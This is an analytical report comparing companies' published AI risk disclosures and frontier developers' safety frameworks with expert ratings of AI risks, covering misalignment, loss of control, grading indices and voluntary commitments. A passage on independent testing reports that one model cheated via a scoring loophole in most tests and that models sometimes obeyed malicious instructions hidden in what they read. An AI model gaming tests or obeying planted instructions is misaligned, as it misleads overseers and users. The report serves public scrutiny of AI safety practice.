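Two of the researchers' choices may make developers look worse than they are. First, they included a broad group of companies. Only three of the 13, Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, have building general-purpose models as their main AI role. The other ten include Apple, Samsung, the chipmaker AMD and China Mobile, which have less reason to write about dangerous capabilities. Second, the researchers excluded system cards and other documents about single models because they were studying companies rather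 than products. A developer that tests its models for deception would most naturally report the results in those documents. Including them would probably raise the acknowledgment rates for misalignment and dangerous capabilities, but it would have little effect on the rates for power centralization or competitive dynamics, which model testing can't detect.

Lack of transparency is the only widely acknowledged risk on which developers hardly differ from everyone else (23% against 18%). This may be because their customers have a stronger motive to complain about it. Citigroup, for instance, wrote that most model developers don't disclose their training data, so users have to trust them blindly.

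### What the comparison with the experts measures

For each of the 23 risks with a usable rating, Saeri and colleagues compared the panel's estimated chance of severe or catastrophic harm with the percentage of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged the risk. The rank correlation was −0.16 (95% interval −0.54 to 0.28). With the panel's ratings under pragmatic mitigations, it was −0.26 (−0.65 to 0.20). There is therefore no sign that companies acknowledge severe risks more often, but 23 risks are too few to rule out a weak tendency to do so, or a moderate tendency to acknowledge them less often.

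The result doesn't depend much on which companies or risks one includes. The same calculation gives a correlation of almost exactly zero with the published estimates for the 1,000 largest companies, and about −0.1 with the rates for the 13 developers. Excluding power centralization, competitive dynamics and loss of consensus reality, which arguably no single firm can fix, raises the correlation for the top 100 only to about 0.1.

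This is the rank test from the previous section with mentions in place of mitigations, so it measures coverage. A company either acknowledges a risk or doesn't, and can't give a severe risk more weight than a mild one. If every company acknowledged all 24 risks, the most thorough disclosure possible, every risk's acknowledgment rate would be 100% and the rates would show no relation to the panel's severity ranking.

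The rates also combine the choices of very different companies. Banks might write only about fraud, drug companies only about biased data, and carmakers only about unreliable software. Even if each is right about its own main risk, their combined list could bear no relation to a ranking of risks for the whole world.

The researchers coded the mitigations that companies described and planned to link each one to a risk, which would have helped them assess proportionality, but most descriptions were too vague. Human coders also often disagreed about which kind of mitigation a passage described, with agreement scores of only 0.24 to 0.42. The paper therefore reports only whether a company described any mitigation.

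Comparing companies' acknowledgements with the panel's ratings of each sector's vulnerability partly addresses the problem, because it tests whether companies mention the risks that threaten their own industry. Among the 100 largest companies, a company was 7.4 percentage points more likely to acknowledge a risk for each additional point of vulnerability on the panel's five-point scale (95% interval 4.0 to 10.8). Even so, companies in sectors that the panel considered extremely vulnerable to a risk did not acknowledge it 77% of the time.

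This relation may arise partly because technology companies write more about AI. The panel rated the information sector extremely vulnerable to 22 of the 23 risks, so its long disclosures raise the acknowledgement rate for extreme vulnerability whichever risks they mention. Comparing risks within one sector avoids this problem. The largest finance companies acknowledged, on average, 15% of the risks to which their sector is extremely vulnerable and 5% of those to which it is highly vulnerable, which fits the pattern. In trade, transport and utilities, companies acknowledged risks of moderate vulnerability slightly more often than those of high vulnerability, but this group has only eight companies.

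Companies did not appear more likely to acknowledge the risks for which the panel held them more responsible. Those that supply chips, data and computing power acknowledged discrimination more often (48%) than environmental harm (40%), although the panel held them almost fully responsible for environmental harm and barely responsible for discrimination. This comparison has little power to detect an effect among general-purpose developers, because the panel's responsibility scores for them all lie between 4.0 and 4.9.

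### Why other counts differ

Other studies have found that between 4% and 72% of companies disclose AI risks. The highest figure is The Conference Board's, for the S&P 500. It is more fairly compared with the MIT estimate for the 1,000 largest companies, of which 38% acknowledged a risk, than with the MIT figure of 68% for the 100 largest, because at most 100 of the S&P 500 can belong to that smaller group.

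Geography may explain some of the gap, since S&P 500 firms must describe their risks under US law, while more than half of the companies in the MIT sample are based elsewhere. But the definition of an AI risk probably matters more. The largest study of US annual filings, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, covered over 30,000 filings from more than 7,000 companies. According to Saeri and colleagues, it found that companies mostly discussed legal and competitive concerns. A retailer that fears losing customers to a rival with better AI faces a material risk that fits none of the 24 MIT domains, because the competitive dynamics domain covers only races that give developers or states a reason to neglect safety.

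In British annual reports, the share of companies that acknowledge AI risk depends heavily on whether any mention counts or only a substantive disclosure. Jaworski (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used language models to classify 9,821 reports from 1,362 UK-listed companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports contained a disclosure that Jaworski classed as substantive, about one in ten of those that mentioned the risk. The whole collection contained only seven reports of actual harm from AI. If the one-in-ten ratio also held for the MIT sample, which it may not, only about 4% of the 1,000 largest companies would have made a substantive disclosure.

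Partnership on AI chose its 50 companies to include 25 technology firms and 25 others, so a percentage from its review wouldn't describe companies in general. It found that the companies covered similar topics, such as bias, privacy, liability and security, but that the substance varied a great deal. It also found that risks tend to appear in financial filings, while policies and effects on people often appear in sustainability reports. A study of financial filings alone will therefore miss much of what companies write about harm to others. The MIT researchers read both kinds of document.

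The largest of these projects by number of data points is the AI Company Data Initiative, which the Thomson Reuters Foundation runs with the UN agency UNESCO to collect information on how companies govern AI. The foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) draws on 100,000 data points from almost 3,000 companies. Thomson Reuters reported from the same initiative that 68% of companies with an AI strategy had not adequately assessed its wider effects on society. By coincidence, 68% is also the share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged an AI risk. The Thomson Reuters figure counts failures, covers only companies with an AI strategy, and applies a higher standard, because it concerns whether a company has examined its effects on society rather than merely mentioned one.

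### Risk to the company and risk to the public

These counts differ mainly because some measure risks to a company and others measure risks the company poses. The risk factors that US companies have had to list since 2005 are risks to the company. Listing many risks that may never happen can help ward off shareholder lawsuits (Fortune, 2024), so company lawyers have good reason to include anything that might cost investors money.

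The MIT categories describe harms to society, but many of the statements counted under them are about harm to the company. In an example from Saeri and colleagues, PepsiCo warns in its annual report that generative AI could help attackers write new malware and increase the company's own cybersecurity risk. They count this under weapons and cyberattacks, along with a passage in Google's safety framework about models that could carry out attacks. Only Google's passage is about the mass harm that the experts had in mind.

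The category "devaluation of human effort" has the same problem. It covers artists, writers and other workers losing their livelihood or standing to machines. Itōchū, a Japanese trading company, addressed this directly by writing about AI copies of performers' voices. But Disney's example is about whether copyright will protect works made with AI, and Apple's is about the use of other people's copyrighted material in AI systems. Blackstone's example for loss of privacy includes confidential information reaching its competitors, and the mining company Vale's example for disinformation is about fake news that damages Vale.

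The paper doesn't report how many acknowledgements are of this kind. If they are common, the 35% for weapons and cyberattacks overstates how many companies recognise the danger that worried the experts. The mismatch between companies and experts would then be even larger, because this is the only one of the five most severe risks that more than a fifth of the largest companies acknowledged.

Whether a risk threatens the company also helps to explain which risks companies don't acknowledge. A biased hiring tool can lead to a lawsuit, a deepfake can trick an employee into making a payment, and a leak of customer data can bring a fine. Loss of consensus reality, in which people stop sharing a common set of facts, harms society as a whole, and there is no obvious company to sue. Saeri and colleagues similarly say that their results are consistent with companies neglecting risks that harm markets,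 institutions and the public.

Self-interest only partly explains why companies acknowledge environmental harm. Most of the damage falls on the public, yet 16% of the largest companies and seven of the 13 developers acknowledged it. Large companies already publish sustainability reports with a section on energy use, where they can include AI's electricity consumption, but they have no such section for concentration of power. This suggests that existing reporting habits, as well as self-interest, affect what companies mention.

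Partnership on AI argues that formal reports should cover AI's effects on people and the environment because these can affect the business too. But this argument applies only to harms that eventually affect the company that caused them.

### How far to trust the MIT results

Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which also paid for the expert survey, sponsored the company study and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues report that the bank did not influence the data, analysis or conclusions. The sample does not include the bank, but it does include National Australia Bank, one of its main rivals.

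These percentages are uncertain because human coders often disagreed about how to classify passages. In a test on 500 passages, pairs of coders agreed on whether a passage acknowledged any risk with a kappa of 0.43 to 0.72. The overlap between the risks they chose, measured as the number both coders chose divided by the number either chose, averaged between 0.48 and 0.64. The language model agreed with the human coders about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. With this much disagreement, the gap between fraud (29%) and weapons and cyberattacks (35%) is too small to read much into, but the gap between discrimination (41%) and power centralization (0%) is far too large for coding disagreements to explain.

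The search for passages is also unlikely to have produced the zeros. It picked up every passage containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence", so it would have missed a company's discussion of the concentration of power only if neither term appeared nearby. A missing document is a more likely source of error. Few companies accepted the invitation to check the record, and the paper doesn't describe the changes they asked for.

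The age of the documents may be a larger problem, because companies' reports are changing quickly. The main search ended on 15 February 2026, before many companies had published their annual reports for 2025, and about a quarter of the documents date from 2024 or earlier. The paper also quotes SAP and Baidu documents from May 2026, so the researchers judged some companies on newer evidence than others. Mentions rose so fast in Britain and the United States that a repeat of the study today would probably find fewer silent companies. It is less clear whether it would find more about power centralization, since the recent growth in US filings has come mainly from legal and competitive concerns.

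The most important gap is the absence of private developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and China's DeepSeek. Studies of annual filings leave out the American ones too. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) blame this on changes made by the JOBS Act, a 2012 US law, which let large private firms avoid public reporting. They want those changes reversed.

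## How do frontier developers' safety frameworks compare with expert concern?

The leading frontier developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all publish safety frameworks. All five frameworks cover dangerous capabilities as well as weapons and cyberattacks, two of the five risks the MIT panel rated most severe. None covers the other three, which are competitive dynamics, power centralization and false information.

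The MIT group does not appear to have extended its company study to private developers, so this comparison relies on other work. Staff at the Future of Life Institute recorded which risks each framework names and which thresholds it sets, and reviewers used these notes to grade the companies for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Sorting the named risks into MIT's 24 domains takes some judgement, but most fit easily.

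The notes describe the frameworks as they stood on 3 June 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had updated theirs that spring, while xAI's dated from August 2025 and OpenAI's from April 2025. OpenAI has since begun rewriting its framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic has two frameworks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy covers the most extreme risks, and its Frontier Compliance Framework uses the law's lower thresholds for catastrophe.

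### What the frameworks cover

| Danger | Closest MIT risk domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | Under study | Yes | Under study | Only as "weapons of mass destruction" |
| Cyberattacks | Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
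| Harmful manipulation | Disinformation and influence | Exploratory | No | Exploratory | No | No |
| Automated AI research | Dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sabotage and loss of control | AI misalignment | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Automated AI research means AI that does the work of building better AI. Developers worry about it because capabilities could then improve faster than safeguards. OpenAI is rated "partly" for loss of control because it has no threshold for that risk, though it lists long-range autonomy as a research subject and requires safeguards against misalignment once a model becomes capable enough in other ways.

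Under MIT's classification, all five developers address weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities and, at least in part, misalignment. Two address disinformation and influence. Developers discuss AI security vulnerabilities mainly to stop people from stealing a model or tricking it into misbehaving. Their frameworks don't cover the other 19 domains.

The frameworks' match with expert concern looks better when risks are ranked by their chance of causing a catastrophe, which the frameworks exist to prevent. Misalignment then replaces false information in the top five, so the frameworks cover three of the five. They also match expert concern much better than the documents of the 13 listed developers in the MIT company study. Most of those developers acknowledged discrimination, which no safety framework covers, but did not acknowledge dangerous capabilities or misalignment.

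The law partly explains why the frameworks resemble one another. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Anthropic's compliance framework has exactly these four categories. But the code also requires developers to look for other large-scale risks.

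American state laws are narrower. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York and Illinois use the same definition. The definition excludes even large harms if they build up gradually, as power centralization and unemployment usually do.

Meta applies a stricter filter, considering only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, impossible without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or beyond repair. False information doesn't qualify because people spread plenty of it without AI. A permanent concentration of power might qualify because it would be hard to reverse, but Meta doesn't include it.

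One of the institute's reviewers complained of an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and wrote that developers don't discuss how they choose which risks to cover. That seems the fairest criticism of the frameworks' scope, because a developer may have good reasons to leave out 19 domains, but readers can't assess them unless the developer explains them.

### What other company documents add

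Developers respond to some of the risks missing from their safety frameworks in other ways. Google DeepMind puts a hidden watermark in its models' output, which helps people recognise AI-generated material and so is relevant to disinformation and loss of consensus reality. OpenAI regularly reports on malicious uses of its systems that it has disrupted, and these reports can cover fraud and influence campaigns. Several developers publish descriptions of how their models should behave, and these can address false information, toxic content and overreliance.

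Overreliance shows why the quality of these other documents matters. The MIT panel ranked it only 20th by severity, but families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths in which chatbots allegedly encouraged people to harm themselves. One of the institute's reviewers called the usual focus of risk assessments "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". Each incident involves too few deaths to reach a framework's threshold, so the frameworks don't cover them.

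Some developers have also responded to competitive dynamics outside their frameworks. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. These statements go further than anything the MIT study found at the 13 listed developers, none of which acknowledged the risk. But as the Future of Life Institute points out, the companies would pause only if well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. They also did not say what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

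The companies' closest response to power centralization is their legal structure. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. This could stop shareholders from forcing a reckless decision, but it does not limit how much power the company itself acquires. It therefore only weakly addresses the panel's concern about the owners of powerful AI systems.

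A developer can publish more safety documents without covering more risks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company contains models in isolated environments during research, how it tests and monitors them when its own staff use them, and how it protects against misuse and misalignment after release. The document adds detail on risks that OpenAI's framework already covered.

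### Risks that a capability threshold can't reach

Safety frameworks link safeguards to test results. This approach works for dangers that show up in a single model before release and that the developer can reduce alone.

False information meets all these conditions. A developer could measure how often a model gives wrong medical advice and hold back its release until the rate falls below a limit. It could do the same for discrimination, leaks of personal data and toxic content. A developer that leaves these risks out of its framework is therefore choosing to do so, which is defensible if it deals with them in its system cards and other policies.

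Competitive dynamics, governance failure and unemployment don't meet the conditions, because none of them can be observed by looking at one model alone. A framework can even add to the race between developers. The institute's reviewers found that developers' commitments generally loosen when competitors don't adopt similar ones, so competition appears in the frameworks mainly as a reason for developers to do less.

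Power centralization is the clearest gap between the developers' documents and the experts' ratings, because a safety framework could cover part of this risk and no other company document covers it well. A developer can't test for market dominance, but it could test whether a model would help a small group seize power illegally, and it could promise not to reserve its most capable model for itself. Neither step would prevent one company from becoming too powerful by selling a very good product.

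### How detailed are the commitments?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined what twelve frameworks commit their companies to do. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

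Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer of models for businesses, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve companies had written down for each criterion.

| Part of the framework | What it should contain | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
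| Risk identification | How the company finds known and unknown risks | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk it accepts, and how it measures this | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Which safeguards it will use | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Whole framework | | 18% | 54% |

The ceiling for the whole framework equals the unweighted average of the four parts, which suggests that the weights between parts make little difference, although the weights within them may matter.

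One criterion is whether the company has an executive responsible for risk. Anthropic scored 75% because it describes such a position in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without explaining it. The median was 0%, and the peer ceiling, the best score any company achieved, was 75%.

AI risk management is young, while aviation has had decades to learn from crashes, and Stelling and colleagues accept to some extent that this excuses the low scores. The excuse is most convincing for risk analysis, where even the peer ceiling is only 39% because nobody yet knows how to do it well. It is least convincing for governance, because companies can appoint a risk officer or give internal auditors a role without any scientific progress, yet seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit.

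The scores also show that a company can address a risk while committing to very little. All five frontier developers address loss of control in some way, but the researchers found that most describe research they hope to do rather than safeguards they will apply. On the four-level scale for company responses, such plans rate no higher than a commitment to act. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet.

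These scores rate the developers' documents rather than their practices. The researchers mostly checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring is subjective. Three of the five frontier developers have since revised their frameworks, but the reviewers who read the newer versions for the 2026 index made much the same complaints about vague thresholds and weak oversight.

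### How much risk do developers accept?

All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating their risk tolerance. This is the most serious weakness for judging proportionality because it rules out the tolerance test. A complete risk tolerance specifies a harm and the maximum probability of it that the company will allow. The five frontier developers specify the harm, with varying precision, but not the probability.

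| Developer | Harm that the framework aims to prevent | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (compliance framework) | For example, more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe" harm, and "significant" but not severe harm, without definitions | Not stated |
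| Meta | Eight specific outcomes involving cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, or loss of control | Not stated |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | Any "non-trivial" risk counts |

The developers' thresholds for harm aren't too high. OpenAI's financial threshold is similar to the MIT panel's for a catastrophe, but its threshold for deaths is hundreds of times lower. Fifty deaths, the figure in Anthropic's compliance framework, would count only as "substantial" harm on the MIT scale, two levels below catastrophe. The frameworks cover a narrow range of harms, but within that range they include events much smaller than the experts' worst cases.

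The missing probability matters more, because companies that tolerate different levels of risk could publish the same framework, with the same definition of catastrophe and the same promise of strong safeguards. In an invented example, 1,000 people a year try to use a model to prepare a biological attack. The model's safeguards stop 99% of them, and one in 1,000 of the rest goes on to kill more than 50 people. The chance of such an attack is then about 1% a year. A company that tolerates a 2% chance a year could release the model as it is. A company that tolerates 0.1% a year, the figure that British nuclear regulators tentatively set for a major disaster, would need safeguards that stop 99.9% of attempts.

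Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead of a risk tolerance. OpenAI, for instance, calls a capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. At High, the company requires safeguards against misuse, misalignment and theft, and at Critical it may have to halt development until it has them. Thresholds are a sensible way to decide when to act, but they don't determine how well the safeguards must work, and the remaining risk depends on that.

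Most of the capability thresholds are described in words rather than numbers. Meta uses scores on hacking exercises to decide whether a model needs closer examination for cyber risk, but discloses no comparable scores for chemical and biological weapons. xAI has numerical limits for biology and chemistry and for loss of control, but the Future of Life Institute says xAI doesn't connect them to any specific way that harm could occur or explain which safeguards a breach would trigger. Compliance with such limits is easy to check, but it might not make anyone safer.

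Developers have good reason to publish a range of probabilities and explain their assumptions, since a precise figure could give false confidence. They could reply that any probability would be a guess, and nobody has good data on how many people would try to build a biological weapon with a chatbot. But this doesn't justify publishing nothing, because a developer that releases a model has already decided that the risk is low enough. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that doesn't state its risk tolerance still has one, which it reveals only indirectly through the safeguards it chooses. Stating the tolerance would also let outsiders notice if the company later relaxed it.

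The researchers would also accept a tolerance without a number, if it were described in terms that outsiders could check rather than words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Anthropic comes close in its recommendations for the whole industry, where it writes that developers should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing their models. "Significantly" is still open to dispute, but the recommendation does describe the result that safeguards should achieve. Anthropic's own commitments are less ambitious and consist largely of maintaining certain protections and publishing more about its models.

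The EU code of practice is more demanding. Its signatories agree to set clear, measurable limits on acceptable risk for each large-scale risk they identify, to justify those limits, and to leave a margin for error. Anthropic's compliance framework refers to risk tiers with safety margins, and allows the acceptable level of risk to depend on the scale and probability of the harm. That is the right principle, but an outsider can't apply it to a particular model without figures or a more exact description.

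### What grades can and can't show

The 2026 index grades companies on much more than their frameworks. Seven reviewers, mostly professors of computer science or specialists in AI governance, assessed nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute grouped the indicators into six areas and averaged the area scores to produce an overall score. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), eight reviewers assessed eight companies on 35 indicators. The best overall grade was a C+ in both editions.

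| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) | D− | F |
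| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F (0.33) | F | F |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03, to just below the 2.3 boundary, and one passage of the 2026 edition still lists its grade as C+. The panel's membership also changed, and the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The scores of xAI and DeepSeek fell by about half a point, which is harder to dismiss.

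Existential safety, which concerns extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, got the lowest grades in both editions. In winter 2025 the top three companies got a D and the other five an F. In 2026 the nine letter grades for existential safety averaged 0.4, while the averages for the other areas ranged from 1.0 to 1.6. The reviewers found that even the top three had no explicit strategy for existential safety, and gave them credit mainly for their research and their support of outside researchers.

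Each area has its own grading standard, so the grades don't quite show that companies do least about the largest risk. A C for current harms means occasional moderate failures, while a good grade for existential safety requires a credible plan for controlling AI more capable than any that exists. Perhaps nobody has such a plan, in which case low grades reflect how hard the problem is as well as how little companies have done. The grades do support the narrower conclusion that companies are building towards this kind of AI without having shown that they could control it.

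The overall grade is an even worse measure of proportionality. It gives existential safety the same weight as information sharing, so a company can make up for a missing control plan by publishing its models' instructions. If existential safety counted for half of the total, Anthropic's score would drop from 2.66 to about 2.2. The index also has no grade for several of the risks the panel rated most severe. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to measure some harms, including concentration of power.

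The reviewers' written findings are more useful here than the letter grades. They noted that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review, which would compare how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Almost no company had an independent review of its safety tests, and OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished only after its own staff had been using the model widely. So even for weapons and cyberattacks, which every framework covers, companies publish little of the strongest evidence about the danger and the safeguards.

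The grades also don't describe how the models behave. *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, a 2026 eWeek article, cautions that they don't certify the safety of individual models in use. Google DeepMind's single grade of C, for example, doesn't show how widely its models' results varied in tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, which iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes. Google's Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, and gave in about 2.5% of the time. But Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of tests that offered a loophole for scoring well without doing the task, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

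### Is the grader fair?

Mistral, the French company that came last, replied that the index doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, which puts it at a disadvantage on some indicators, such as whether users can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models and scored more than twice as high. Companies that release open models can still publish safety frameworks, and Mistral had signed an international commitment to set thresholds for intolerable risk.

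Companies can also respond through the institute's survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai did so in 2026, and the other four did not. Taking part reduces the chance that reviewers overlooked something, but it doesn't mean that a company accepts its grade.

A stronger objection is that the institute campaigns on the issue it grades. When the winter 2025 edition came out, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants" and were lobbying against binding standards, The American Bazaar reported. The index reflects some of the same views. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable, though a company could reject that ban and still manage its risks well. Others cover the company's position on AI safety laws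 and whether it answered the institute's survey.

But these three indicators can't explain the low grades. They are among the ten indicators for information sharing, an area that makes up a sixth of the overall score. If reviewers weighted the ten equally, the three would account for 5% of the total. None of them affects the grade for existential safety.

The choice of reviewers could matter more. The institute selected them for expertise and a lack of conflicts of interest, but people with no financial stake can still have strong opinions, and one of the seven leads a group that advocates AI regulation. The institute publishes the evidence but keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't check whether a few severe reviewers pulled the averages down. Anyone can confirm that Mistral has no safety framework, but the decision to give Anthropic's framework a B− rather than an A− depends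 on the reviewers' standards.

SaferAI's study also put Anthropic first, but this is only limited confirmation because the institute used SaferAI's list of indicators and some of its evidence to assess the frameworks. Their standards also clearly differ. Anthropic's framework scored 34% against the practices of nuclear power and aviation in SaferAI's study, while the institute's reviewers gave the company a B−, although Anthropic had revised the framework between the two assessments.

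### Developers' own risk ratings

Developers also rate the risks of their own models. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This is consistent with the MIT panel's concern about weapons and cyberattacks. But OpenAI rated what the model can do, while the panel estimated how much harm will occur, and an extremely capable model can cause little harm if its safeguards work.

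Anthropic and the experts on the MIT panel seem to disagree about the risk from misalignment. Anthropic rated it "very low" in its July 2026 system card and "low" in its September 2026 system card. The panel put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment by 2030 at about 17% under business as usual, or 9% with pragmatic mitigations.

Both could be right, because Anthropic rated one model at a time and the panel rated the whole world over five years. Suppose that developers release 100 frontier models in that period and that each is equally likely to cause a catastrophe, independently of the others. If *p* is the chance for each model, then:

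1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.17

This gives a *p* of about 0.19%, or 1 in 540. Across 100 such models, a chance that many people would call low accumulates to the panel's 17%. For the panel's 9%, the chance per model would be about 1 in 1,060.

The risk per model is much higher if only a few models are dangerous. If five are capable enough to cause a catastrophe, each would need a 3.7% chance of doing so to produce the same 17% total. The models may also fail together, since developers train them in similar ways and could all overlook the same flaw. In the extreme case where either all of them fail or none does, each model's risk is the full 17%, and "low" would be wrong if the panel is right. The panel was also considering future models, which will probably be more capable than the ones Anthropic rated, and developers with weaker safeguards.

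The panel's estimate doesn't refute Anthropic's rating, but the rating offers little reassurance about the total risk across the industry. Every developer could honestly describe each of its models as low-risk while the industry ran a risk that few people would accept. The same problem arises when companies measure their risk against their competitors', as Stelling and colleagues found that several do. By that standard, a model that is no more dangerous than its rivals adds little risk, even if all of them are dangerous.

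A verbal rating also makes the comparison difficult. "Low" could mean 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 50, and the change from "very low" to "low" could be a slight increase or a tenfold one. Anthropic has an incentive to choose the milder word, while few panel members had seen a frontier developer's safeguards from the inside.

Anthropic's risk reports are closer to what the panel rated. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company publishes one every three to six months, separately from its model releases, to discuss the risks of its AI systems and explain why it decided to continue. A report can cover several models at once, including their combined effect. But each report covers only one company, and no developer is responsible for adding up the risks from all developers.

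## Have developers kept their published commitments as risk rose?

A developer can write an excellent safety framework and then not follow it, so the grades in the previous section aren't enough to judge how well companies respond to risk. Most safety commitments are easy to keep at first. For example, a promise to stop training once a model reaches a danger threshold requires nothing of the developer until a model reaches it. The developer then has to either keep the promise and lose money and market position, or break or rewrite it.

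OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023 but didn't rate any model "Critical", its highest level, until September 2026. A good record from before then is therefore weak evidence that it will keep its commitments as risk rises. A developer may have a good reason to rewrite a commitment, such as a badly designed original rule. But others can't rely on a rule that a company can relax whenever it becomes inconvenient.

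### Promises to governments

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed in July. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, reporting publicly on what the models can do, and protecting model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

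In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded as in the original text. They then looked for evidence in documents that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise, including when the researchers found no relevant document.

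The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, at 13% (four indicators). The six highest scores went to the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) earned only about half the available points. This is worrying because someone who steals a capable model's weights may well want them for a cyberattack or a weapon, which are among the dangers that most concerned the MIT panel. But companies have an obvious reason not to describe their defences against theft. Wang and colleagues also point out that some signatories largely don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect.

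Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company that kept the other seven without publicizing it could still score zero on them. But some indicators are easy to satisfy. One requires only that the company take steps to protect children. The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything, since OpenAI might have tested its models without them.

The next large set of promises came in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments secured commitments from 16 companies at a summit in Seoul. More organisations joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that the signatories said they would not develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. This promise is much more demanding than a promise to take steps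 to protect children, because it could force a company to abandon a product.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked in February 2025 whether companies had kept their Seoul promises. According to its press release, published in Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), most of the companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, "failed to live up to every component" of the promise. This presumably means that they missed at least one component, not all of them. Meta and xAI now have safety frameworks, while Mistral still had none in mid-2026.

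The SaferAI study of twelve frameworks written after the Seoul summit doesn't show whether companies kept their commitments, because it scored the texts and not the companies' behaviour. In it, Stelling and colleagues gave lower marks to "we may consider" than to "we will". They also note that an outside auditor can hold a company to account even without a firm promise, by checking what it does.

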